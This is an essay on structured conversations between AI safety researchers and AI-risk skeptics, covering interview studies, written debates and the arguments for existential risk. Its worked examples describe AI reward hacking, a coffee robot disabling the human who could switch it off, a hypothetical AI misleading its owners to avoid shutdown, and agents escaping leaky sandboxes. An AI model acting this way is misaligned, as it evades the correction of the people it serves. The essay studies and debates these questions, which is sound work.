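# Structured dialogue between AI safety researchers and skeptics of AI risk

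## The dispute over AI risk and what makes a conversation structured

Researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. Some computer scientists, philosophers and heads of AI companies think the danger is real enough to deserve urgent attention. Others, just as senior, think the danger is negligible or the arguments for it are unsound. The founders of the modern field are also divided. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried.

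For almost two decades, people on both sides have tried to reason with each other in interviews, letters, debates, tournaments and workshops. A participant counts as concerned if she puts a substantial probability, typically 10% or more, on AI causing an existential catastrophe this century, and as a skeptic if she thinks that probability is very low or rejects the arguments for the risk. Many skeptics worry a lot about other harms from AI.

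### The argument in five premises

Writers cut the case for concern into different numbers of steps. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used six premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates them as shorter claims, with separate ones for whether a system pursues goals over long periods and whether it knows that it is an AI. Five premises are enough to place most disputes:

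1. AI far beyond human ability is possible.
2. People may build it within decades.
3. It may have goals that its makers did not intend.
4. Such a system would seek power and resist correction.
5. People would fail to stop it.

The case for premise 1 starts from the tight physical limits of the human brain. It runs on about 20 watts, it has to fit inside a skull, and its neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a computer's clock can run about ten million times faster. Carlsmith thinks it very likely that systems without those limits could plan, learn and communicate much better than people do. Premise 2 adds a date, 2070, which he chose so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claim came true. In conversations about dates, the usual marker is strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans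 can do, at least as well, and faster and more cheaply.

Premise 3 concerns alignment, the task of getting an AI system to behave as its makers and users intend. Engineers reward a system in training, but the reward does not always match what they wanted. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026), a skeptic, describes a program that was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes and that put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another program, trained to open chests with keys in levels full of keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. People concerned about AI risk expect similar errors in far more capable systems, where the errors would be serious. In a radio report, Kaste (2025) says that Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and others who share his fears also worry because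 the machine-learning methods behind ChatGPT have made alignment harder to work out.

Premise 4 rests on an idea that philosophers call instrumental convergence. Whatever its final goal, a system is more likely to reach it if it keeps running, gathers resources and keeps the goal unchanged. It therefore has a reason to resist when its makers try to switch it off or retrain it, even without malice. Premise 5 has a fast form and a slower one. In the fast form, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs, the system has by this stage improved itself far beyond human intelligence and can foresee any countermeasure. Carlsmith relies much less on rapid self-improvement, so a skeptic who shows that progress will be gradual weakens the fast form of premise 5 but leaves much of Carlsmith's argument intact.

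Since every premise has to hold, a person's probability for the whole chain is the chance of premise 1, times the chance of premise 2 given premise 1, and so on. Someone who gives each of the five premises 80% ends up at about 33%, and someone who gives each 50% ends up at about 3%. Someone who gives four premises 80% but the remaining one only 5% ends up at 2%, so she is a skeptic because of a single claim. Carlsmith's estimate for his six premises was about 5% by 2070 when he made the report public in April 2021. By May 2022 he had raised it to above 10%.

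Skeptics object to arguments for AI risk that depend on a long chain of steps, because the catastrophe doesn't happen if any step fails. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) report this objection in *AI Risk Skepticism* and answer that AI already does harm and will do more as it grows more capable. That seems to miss the point, since present harm does not make any of the later steps more likely. Carlsmith could give a better answer, because he presents his chain as only one version of the worry, and catastrophe could still happen in other ways if one of its steps failed.

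People in the field call an overall estimate of this kind p(doom), the probability of doom. Two people's estimates may refer to different events. Carlsmith counts the permanent disempowerment of humanity as a catastrophe, while Swoboda and colleagues propose to reserve "existential risk" for extinction. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) write in *Views on AI aren't binary* that people across the spectrum criticize p(doom) as subjective, alarmist and unscientific. Still, an organizer can ask for it before and after a conversation to measure how much a participant's estimate changed. Some organizers also turn to superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts in scored tournaments. How far their skill at short-term questions carries over to forecasting a catastrophe decades away is open to dispute.

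### What the skeptics reject

Sorting skeptics by the premise they reject is fairer, and more useful to anyone planning a conversation, than sorting their arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", as Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy do. Their approach assumes from the start that the arguments are wrong.

Some skeptics doubt that AI far beyond human ability is near, or that the idea makes sense. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026) that superintelligence is a "science-fiction term". Jordan says Hinton believes that scientists have figured out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon, copy it at will and pool what the copies learn. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. Others accept premise 1 but dispute the date. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy found skeptics who think superintelligent machines are hundreds or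 thousands of years away, and one who compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. They quote a reply that people are already pouring resources into developing such machines, which is like moving to Mars without asking what anyone will breathe there.

LeCun is the best-known of those who think such systems can be controlled. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company's platform, Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done what people asked of them, that the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky, and that such incidents are "totally preventable". Someone concerned about AI risk could accept all of this and still worry, because premise 5 is about whether people will actually take the precautions.

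Thorstad attacks premise 4. He argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power would help it reach its goals, much less pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Those concerned about AI risk must show that AI systems will lack such competing values or give them far too little weight. He also offers a small experiment against premise 3. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine itself a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models understand what people mean, but weaker evidence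 about what a more capable system would do. Thorstad himself lists the concern that a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will spread slowly through the economy. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, which does not mean harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they describe a long causal chain between a gain in capability and its effect on society. They argue that risks arise when people deploy a system, and that deployment gives institutions many chances to step in. They are mostly denying premise 5, though the original essay also touches on premise 1. Its outline, quoted by Stephens in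 *AI as Normal Technology*, describes superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as AI that improves itself, and said that people should take that possibility seriously.

Other critics think the whole topic distracts from harms that AI does now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues find this argument in remarks by the researcher Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta. The full argument is that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussion, and draws the attention of companies and legislators away from present problems. Swoboda and colleagues answer that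 nobody has shown that the talk causes the investment, which the success of ChatGPT explains more simply, and that more money could fund work on both present and future problems. Even if the distraction argument succeeded completely, all five premises could still be true, since a true claim can also distract people. A conversation about whether the premises hold will therefore not address such a critic's objection, unless she also doubts the premises.

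Skeptics often reject more than one premise. Mitchell considers it very unlikely that AI would escape control, and does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Jordan, who doubts the concept, also says that doom talk does harm once it becomes the dominant discourse. LeCun rejects several premises at a time. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said in Seoul in October 2026 that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, that with proper safety standards AI is safer to develop than a jet, and that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly.

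This mixing is one reason "two camps" is a simplification. Bristow and colleagues describe the usual caricature, in which an "Ethics" camp cares about present harms and an "Alignment" camp about extinction. They agree that the two differ over how likely uncontrollable AI is, but they also list many questions that cut across the divide, such as whether companies should release powerful models openly, and groups that fit neither label, such as security professionals and the open-source community. The divide doesn't follow party politics either. Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren took the same side on an AI bill. People concerned about AI risk may also disagree among themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 safety experts, conducted to learn which of their views were consensus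 and which were contested, because so many existed only "in people's heads".

### What counts as structured dialogue

The philosopher Douglas Walton defines a type of dialogue by the situation that starts it, the goals of each participant and the aim of the whole. Structured dialogue about AI risk starts from a disagreement, and it has further parts that a stranger can check. The participants agree on a question. They have roles, such as interviewer and doubter or proposer and opponent, or they follow rules about who speaks when and for how long. And they leave a record or a result that others can examine: a transcript, a vote, a pair of probabilities, a list of what still divides them. Underneath all this lies a plain requirement, that each side gets to answer the other. (AI safety via debate, despite its name, is a training method in which AI systems argue with each other.)

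An opinion survey has fixed questions and public results, but it is not a dialogue because respondents never answer each other. It could become the first round of one if the organizers showed respondents each other's reasons and then asked the questions again.

A structured conversation needs an agreed question and an obligation to take up the other side's points, and the exchange over a 2023 open letter had neither. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a call for AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter drew over 30,000 signatures. Researchers who work on AI's present harms then criticized it for giving speculative risks too much attention. Both the letter and the criticism were on the public record, but the signatories had asked whether to pause, while the critics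 were answering a question about what deserves attention.

Opponents in a quarrel on social media reply to each other, often within minutes, but they have no fixed question and no rule that keeps them on one. Argumentation theorists call such an exchange eristic. *Dialogue Types And Argumentative Behaviors* (2014) traces both quarrels and persuasion to open conflict and distinguishes them by their goals. In persuasion the parties seek to resolve the conflict, while in a quarrel they mostly want to attack each other verbally. Remarks that could feed a quarrel are common. In the interview with Forlini, for example, LeCun called Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, "deluded" and "crazy". Two people in a thread can still turn a quarrel into a structured dialogue if they agree on one question and take turns.

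Podcast interviews are the hardest case to classify. They have roles, turns and a recording, but often no disagreement, because the host is there to draw the guest out. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and compare guests who had never met. LeCun had argued that personal AI assistants would screen out manipulative AI much as a spam filter does. Roman Yampolskiy had argued that permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is informative, but neither man heard the other's case, and Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that a real exchange might resolve some of the differences and open up others. They also found that 76% of the conclusions in their collection rested on at least one unstated premise. Their models had to infer those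 premises, whereas an opponent in the room could have asked about them. A podcast interview therefore counts as structured dialogue when the host or a second guest holds the opposing view, presses it on a question known in advance, and lets the other person answer.

### Three aims and their tests

People enter these exchanges for different reasons, and an exchange that does well by one standard may do badly by another.

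If the aim is to persuade, success is measured by belief change, the difference between what a person states before and after the exchange, usually as a probability. Whose belief counts depends on the format. A public debater may hope to persuade the audience without expecting to persuade her opponent. Belief change also does not measure accuracy, since a skilled speaker can persuade people of something false.

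Another aim is to find where the two sides disagree. The exchange can succeed without anyone changing their mind, provided both sides accept the same description of their disagreement and that description is narrow enough for evidence to bear on it. Ideally it includes a crux, which is a claim or future event that would change someone's view on the main question if it proved true or occurred.

The most ambitious aim is to find the truth. Walton calls this kind of dialogue inquiry, and it succeeds if its answers turn out to be right. This is hard to check for AI risk, because the main question may stay open for decades, and if AI does cause human extinction, no one will be alive to check the forecast. The participants therefore have to use questions that can be settled sooner, and they must first agree on which of those are relevant to the main one.

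These aims can work against each other. A debater who wants to win has good reason to hide her weakest premise, but people searching for the point of difference need to examine that premise. The same piece of work can also pass one test and fail another. Koçak and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by opponents who agree beforehand on what evidence would count for each side. It took months of structured interaction and produced little convergence. It largely failed as persuasion, but by their account it left a map of the disagreement that outsiders could use.

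## One-to-one conversations and interviews with doubters

The simplest way to find out which premise a doubter rejects is to go through the premises with her one at a time. A safety researcher states one step of the argument and asks whether it seems right. If she agrees, he goes on to the next. If she disagrees, he asks why, perhaps tries a different explanation, and notes whether it helped. He ends up with a record of where she stopped agreeing and what she said. If he does this with many people, he can count how many reject each step and compare their reasons.

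A one-to-one conversation takes few resources, and without an audience nobody loses face by conceding a point. But it gives the interviewer a lot of power. The interviewer chooses the order and wording of the questions, usually knows the argument far better than the guest, and is often the only one who writes anything up afterwards.

### A skeptic's account of one call

In 2024 Jeffrey Ladish and Eli Tyre, two AI safety researchers and activists, put out a public invitation for people who had heard some of the arguments and had used ChatGPT, but didn't see "why or how AI could actually take over". The 30-to-60-minute call would open with a brief case for worrying about near-term existential risk from AI, with room for questions and objections, and then turn into an informal conversation about whatever seemed most relevant to both people.

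One skeptic who accepted described the call in a blog post, *AI Safety*. He had been involved in other interview studies and thought this format was great because Ladish and Tyre presented specific arguments and wanted to hear his response. They seemed most interested in which of the many premises sounded plausible to someone who had not thought deeply about them.

He generally agreed with their description of the world as it is now, but he found superintelligence hard to reason about as a concept. He also doubted that any system would do much better than existing groups of people, such as teams and corporations, which are a higher bar than a single human brain. In notes on an introduction by the safety researcher Richard Ngo, which he read for himself, he questioned the argument from the brain's physical limits. He argued that removing those limits matters only if they are what holds intelligence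 back, and he did not know whether they are. He suspected he would be more capable if he could think a hundred times faster, but he could not tell how much more.

On exponential self-improvement, he agreed that a system with enough resources and a reliable signal of whether it was improving could probably improve itself. But he thought a good signal was hard to get, and that feedback from real life differs in some way from doing more computation on data one already has. Using their own call as an example, he said an AI could learn by talking to people over Zoom, as people do, but only slowly, because conversation is slow.

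They spent much of the hour discussing coordination. He noted that people have become a lot better at working in groups, but the improvement doesn't look exponential, and he expected AIs to have the same difficulties. He then said he might be wrong, because AIs might read each other's memories directly, communicate faster and share goals.

His doubt about forecasts was different, because a better explanation of how AI works would not address it. The case for existential risk consists of predictions, he believes humans are very bad at making them, and he saw few empirical questions that could settle the matter beforehand. He also wrote that he had done almost no thinking about the philosophical issues, so he gives a lot of weight to the consensus among people he regards as experts. A change in that consensus, outside the call, might therefore change his mind.

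He remained skeptical but was interested enough to ask for reading. His account also contains an apparent misunderstanding that the call evidently had not cleared up. He thought the arguments seemed to rely on a consciousness unlike the human kind, which he found essentially impossible to imagine. None of the five premises mentions consciousness, and a system can pursue a goal and resist being switched off without feeling anything.

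### The Gates interviews

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, had already tried something similar on a much larger scale. In February and March 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, Gates paid 97 AI researchers to talk for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's overview page, 92 of them came from a random selection of submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and the other five came from recommendations. The recruiting email asked what researchers saw as the largest benefits and risks of AI. It followed the usual form of an academic survey and "notably didn't mention AI safety", as Gates later told a reader. Usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied.

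The script started with broad questions and worked towards the argument. Gates pointed out that ten years of deep learning had led to GPT-3, and that if money, talent and better hardware kept coming, the result might be systems, including a "CEO AI", general enough to replace all human jobs. Gates then asked whether this would ever happen, and when.

Gates then used the imaginary CEO to make two more arguments. In the first, the CEO's owner tells it to maximize profit, but also not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Researchers don't know how to turn wishes like these into mathematics that a system can optimize. Gates asked what the interviewee thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. In the second, the CEO notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. Since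 it needs their approval, it writes them a one-page memo that leaves out some information. Gates asked whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut down, and whether this was dangerous. The two arguments correspond roughly to premises 3 and 4.

Of the 97 researchers, 73 said at some point that such AI would come eventually. About a third of those 73 thought it would take less than 50 years, and 40% mentioned 50 to 200 years, though several people gave more than one answer. Those who thought it would never happen most often said they couldn't see it coming from current progress.

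Each of the two arguments was accepted by 55 people, or 57%. This count is generous because it includes anyone who called the argument valid even once. At least 18 of the 55 who accepted the argument about designers' intentions also called it invalid in the same conversation. One assistant sorted most of the answers, and Gates did not check all of that work. I would not read much into a difference of a few points, but both arguments clearly divided the interviewees.

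The objections are more informative than the totals. Against the first argument, researchers said that:

- people would solve such problems in the normal course of developing AI;
- humans are badly aligned with each other too;
- testing would catch failures before release;
- designers would choose a better objective;
- alignment does not have to be perfect.

They mostly answered the second by saying that nobody would design a system with such incentives, or that humans or other AI systems would monitor it. Seventeen people said misuse was the bigger problem. Several of these objections are actually objections to premise 5. Someone who expects testing to catch a failure accepts that the failure may occur and denies only that people would let it through. An interviewer who writes down "rejects the alignment argument" has misidentified the premise that person disputes.

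At the end of July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 answered. Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, was surprised by how many replied and by what they said: 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% that it had led them to do something new at work. Among those who had accepted the argument about designers' intentions, 45% reported a lasting effect, against 60% of the rest. Because the question did not cover which beliefs had changed or in which direction, the doubters may have become more worried, or they may have left with better reasons for doubt. None of the people who had said in the interview that they might be interested in alignment research reported doing something new at work.

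### Optimists who knew the argument

Most of Gates's interviewees had never heard of AI alignment. The research group AI Impacts had earlier interviewed people who knew the argument for AI risk well and were still fairly calm about it. *Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default* was part of a 2019 project in which the group looked for reasons to expect advanced AI to be safe without special effort. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) lists the interviewees as Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and the economist Robin Hanson. Bergal and Robert Long did most of the interviewing. They asked whether it was valuable to put significant effort into work that "purports to reduce the risk from advanced AI", a wording that made it easy to say no.

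The "optimists" were optimistic only in relative terms. Shah summarized four of the conversations, including his own, in his newsletter. He put the chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe at around 90%, even without extra work by people focused on the long-term future. Christiano estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. If being concerned means putting the risk at 10% or more, Shah would count as concerned, and Christiano probably would too.

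All of the guests seemed to expect gradual progress, in which AI systems fail in small ways before they fail in catastrophic ones and researchers learn from the small failures. By contrast, Bergal's impression was that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a pessimistic safety organization, generally expected human-level AI to arrive fast, perhaps in a jump, and expected developers to patch a faulty system and redeploy it. The speed of progress was a crux for Shah. If he assumed a sudden jump, his probability of doom rose to 70%, though he added that he was very confused about what such a world would look like. This is a conditional forecast, the probability of one event assuming another has happened, and it shows an opponent which assumption to dispute.

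A reader of *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* on the forum LessWrong wrote that ordinary programmers don't stop to fix broken systems properly, and asked what would make AI developers more careful. The optimists drew little on technical expertise here. Bergal noticed that economists or sociologists might judge many of their reasons better than safety researchers could.

Hanson was the one clear skeptic among those whose reasons Shah summarized. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that AI will deserve a fair bit of effort at some point, but that it is too early now. He compares it to asking people in the year 1000 to build up a field of research on nuclear war or social media addiction, when they would have known nothing useful about either. He argues that innovation mostly consists of many small steps, so AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning. He also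 thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

He also complained that he had kept writing criticism since his early debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the case for doom, but got very little engagement. He said that people worried about AI would rush to answer a famous person's quip at a conference and ignore their most thoughtful long-term critics. He suggested that the interviewers hold an event where the two sides could talk. Shah and Gleave, who work on AI safety, also said that they understood other people's reasons less well than they wanted to, a problem that interviews with optimists alone could do little to solve.

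### The skeptic asks the questions

In 2023 Hanson arranged some of the missing conversations himself. He had heard a rumor that in a forecasting tournament on several global dangers, long discussion had narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters on every danger except AI. This matched his own experience, described in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, that the two sides "tend to talk past each other", so he invited people to talk to him about AI risk and posted most of the recordings. His partners included Katja Grace, Jaan Tallinn, Zvi Mowshowitz and Roman Yampolskiy. Some of the talks fit the definition of structured dialogue better than others. Aaronson's *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future* describes an hour spent on possibilities outside Yudkowsky's doom scenario, which sounds more like joint exploration than a debate between opponents.

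Hanson came away thinking that the best explanation for the differences of opinion is how much a person "others" the AIs, that is, how strongly she sides with humans against them. In his experience, people who feel more partial to humans also tend to see human nature as more fixed, and AIs as more selfish, more deceptive and better at coordinating a revolt. His evidence is that these views go together, which he says would otherwise be puzzling.

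I don't find it very puzzling, because someone who thinks that training will give AI systems strange goals has reason to expect them to deceive and to want them tightly controlled, whatever she feels about AIs as a group. Hanson admits that causality can run both ways. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith objects that Hanson misses much of the core worry, which is whether the protections that keep humans from being murdered or violently disempowered will still hold once AIs have most of the hard power. A commenter on Hanson's post suspected that Hanson imagines descendants with values of their own, while many of his conversation partners may imagine a mindless process with no values.

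Hanson's theory misses the crux of even his own position. He writes that if he felt much more partial to humans, he would still think it far too early for strong regulation, because an apocalypse soon would require too many unlikely things to coincide. Someone who wanted to change his mind would have to persuade him that this is more likely than he thinks, and wouldn't need to change how he feels about AIs.

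### What an interviewer learns and what a persuader learns

An interviewer who only wants to understand can leave a weak argument unchallenged and ask for the next one. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed safety experts this way and found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. The interviews gave a good picture of the range of opinion, but this method does not reveal which of a person's reasons her view depends on.

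A persuader can find out whether an objection is a doubter's crux by answering it. Suppose a researcher says that testing will catch dangerous behavior, and she replies that a capable system might behave well during the tests. If he accepts the reply but his overall view doesn't change, testing was not his crux. However, she cannot easily tell whether he has accepted the reply or is just being polite.

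Gates later tested whether one can predict which researchers a conversation will affect, and found that for the most part one can't. Neither a researcher's expected date for AGI nor her sympathy for the arguments predicted a lasting effect. The useful predictor was her answer when asked directly, during the interview, whether she had changed her mind on anything. Answering yes correlated at 0.49 with reporting a lasting effect months later. However, researchers gave both answers to the same friendly interviewer, so part of the correlation may just reflect a tendency to say yes.

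Gates also learned that researchers who might consider alignment work wanted concrete problems close to their own research rather than general philosophical ideas. Gates (2022), in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, compares the interviews to therapy because the relationship between the two people affects how open the conversation is, however strong the arguments are. This is useful to someone trying to persuade, but it is a problem for an interviewer because the same argument may get a different answer when someone else presents it.

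Skeptics persuade people in conversation too. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania describes interviewing Hanson on his podcast after looking into AI risk for a few months. He came away much more optimistic that his children would reach adulthood.

### Recruitment presented as inquiry

Gates's project gives some support to the suspicion that these conversations are a way of recruiting people, with inquiry as the pretext. The email did not mention AI safety, the interviewer asked many of the researchers whether they would work on alignment, and reading material followed. Gates recommended the transcripts to anyone interested in "outreach with AI researchers". The *AI Risk Discussions* website was meant to be forwarded to technical researchers as well as to present the results. But the project was also research, and Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar* announced Gates's talk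 as a contribution to improving society's poor understanding of how AI researchers see their own work.

Arkose, a nonprofit that made similar calls from December 2023 to June 2025, was open about recruiting. It talked to 311 machine learning professionals and asked whether the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback, and 78% of those said yes, so about 41% of all calls were confirmed successes. Arkose considered it a great outcome to speed up a senior professional's involvement by one to three months. A call that ended with a well-argued objection would count as a failure by that standard. The organization closed for lack of funding.

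The reply to the suspicion is that such talks show which explanations fail, and nobody can learn that from people who already agree. This reply has some merit. Gates reports learning a lot about gaps in their own understanding. The skeptic who talked to Ladish and Tyre hoped the calls would lead to more useful learning resources, and his remark about consciousness shows what those resources might need to explain.

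But an explanation can also fail because the argument is weak. If a doubter says that nobody can forecast such things, clearer wording will not help, yet a recruiter will be tempted to treat her objection as a communication problem. Publishing the conversations offers some protection. In Gates's series, 83 researchers agreed to share anonymized transcripts, so a skeptic can read the exchanges and judge who argued better. It also helps to be open at the start, which Ladish and Tyre did better than Gates, since their invitation said what they believed and what they planned to argue. However, if Gates's email had been about AI risk, it would have drawn more people with strong feelings on the subject, and the sample would have been less representative of the field.

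### Politeness, self-selection and the missing control group

People may call an argument valid out of politeness, especially when the interviewer is friendly and paying for their time. Gates tried to keep the conversations pleasant, and tended not to ask people whether they had changed their minds if they seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have done so. Of the 58 people with a recorded answer, 24 (41%) said they had changed their minds. If everyone else would have said no, the share among all interviewees would be 25%.

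The people who agreed to talk were also unusual. Gates thought the low response rate had favored "friendly, sociable people" who had time, wanted to help or wanted the money, but the email did not select for an interest in AI risk. Ladish and Tyre's callers had volunteered to hear a case for AI takeover, which a firmly dismissive researcher would be unlikely to do. Arkose emailed only the conference authors it considered most likely to benefit from a call.

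None of these projects had a control group. In the five months before the follow-up email, Gates's interviewees kept reading papers, talking to colleagues and seeing new models, and some would have changed their views without any interview. Gates also did not ask them for a probability of catastrophe before and after the conversation, so the project did not measure belief change in the strict sense.

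A better study would not be hard to run. The organizers could recruit volunteers as Gates did, then talk to a random half about AI risk and to the rest about an unrelated question in machine learning. Everyone would estimate the same probability before the conversation, right afterwards and six months later. Someone other than the interviewer should collect the answers, since people may not want to disappoint a person they enjoyed talking to.

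## Long written exchanges

In a written exchange, a skeptic can take a week to reply, look things up, and drop an objection that turns out to be weak, whereas on a call she has to answer within seconds. She can also quote her opponent's exact words, which makes it harder for either of them to attack a position the other doesn't hold. The text stays available, so readers can check years later who predicted what. There is no limit on length, so both writers can include every step of a long argument.

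Each of these advantages has a drawback. Someone with time to think can also choose which paragraphs to answer, and nobody is there to insist on the rest. Conceding a point is harder when the concession will stay in print. Length also puts readers off. The first exchange described here fills a 730-page book, so most people with an opinion about it have probably read only a summary.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the runaway project

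In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. They posted at whatever length they liked, and readers commented underneath. The debate had no moderator or set end date. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* also lists guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects posts on whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or go "foom". The practical question was whether a single project could go from nearly powerless to stronger than the rest of the world before anyone could respond. In one post, Hanson put the chance of this at less than 1% and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. They agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and that somebody should be working on making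 it friendly.

Hanson argued from the history of economic growth, which he divides into three modes. By his account, the human economy doubled roughly every quarter of a million years while people hunted and gathered, roughly every thousand years once they farmed, and roughly every fifteen years after the industrial revolution. The first change sped growth up about 250 times and the second more than 60 times. Hanson expected a third change, which at a similar size would have the world economy doubling every few weeks or months. The mathematician Haggstrom (2013) explains that Hanson expected the cause to be brain emulation, which means running copies of human minds as software.

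But no single village or firm took over the world in either of the earlier changes. New methods spread because people copied, traded for or stole them. Hanson expected the same to happen again, since any one AI project would depend on many tools and ideas from outside.

Yudkowsky answered that these figures come from a world in which the inventors' brains stayed the same. Natural selection built human brains, but those brains did not improve natural selection. People then invented writing and science, which made them far more productive, but they could not use either to redesign the brain. He argued that an AI that can rewrite its own program can use each improvement to look for the next one.

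Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. In a simple version, each unit of improvement lets the system find k more units. If k is below 1, an initial gain of one unit grows to a total of 1/(1 − k), which is two units when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. If k stays even slightly above 1, the gains keep growing until the system runs out of something it needs. Yudkowsky thought steady, moderate growth would require k to stay within a narrow range, and a self-improving system was more likely to stall or improve explosively. As evidence that returns could be high, he pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain enormously increased what the animal could do.

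Hanson tested this idea against the history of the laboratory run by Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse in the 1960s. The laboratory set out to build tools that would help it build better tools. It produced remarkable inventions but did not pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because the tools improved only part of the work and left the researchers' brains as they were. The case shows that a group does not pull far ahead merely because it improves its own tools, but it leaves open how strong the loop would have to be, which was the point in dispute. Shulman also objected to Hanson's view, arguing that even in Hanson's own scenario, the first project to emulate a brain could make many copies of its best researchers and pull ahead.

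Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted to use concepts that economists had already tested on data, such as growth rates and the spread of innovations. Yudkowsky thought no past case was similar enough, so one had to reason from how the mechanism works. More examples could not settle this, because each had a principled reason to discount the other's.

In December Hanson published a post asking what Yudkowsky's core argument was. Yudkowsky replied by stating what he believed, but mostly left out why. They debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, and Hanson wrote a further post in 2014, as Dai and Crowley record in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Neither man adopted the other's position. The most useful result may be Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, which recast the question as one about the returns a system gets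 from investing in its own intelligence. Those returns can be measured, unlike most of the analogies in the original posts.

One reader, an economist writing for Econlib, agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralized way, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. The economist's first reason for doubt was that people learn more about the world from observation than from imagination.

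### LeCun, Russell and the robot that fetches coffee

In 2019 Yann LeCun posted a link on Facebook to "Don't Fear the Terminator", an opinion piece he had written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, which evolution gave humans but which a machine will have only if somebody builds it in. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, objected in the comments, and Yoshua Bengio and others joined in. The discussion had no formal rules, but it focused on whether an AI would seek power if nobody had given it a desire for power. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread.

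Russell answered with a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, but the robot has a button that disables the human first. Russell said that pressing the button is the best strategy for fetching the coffee, and that the robot needs no hatred, emotions or survival instinct to arrive at it.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the robot off with probability p. The robot's expected payoff is 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing the button is better whenever p is above zero.

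According to the text reposted by Parlons Futur, Bengio then wrote in the comment thread that he was curious about LeCun's response to Russell's point. LeCun replied that the robot loses its reason for self-preservation once it has delivered the coffee. He thought that only very stupid designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that competent ones would keep a way to add new safeguards when the machine misbehaved, much as people use laws and education on each other. He added that machines are physically vulnerable, and that a second AI built solely to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power.

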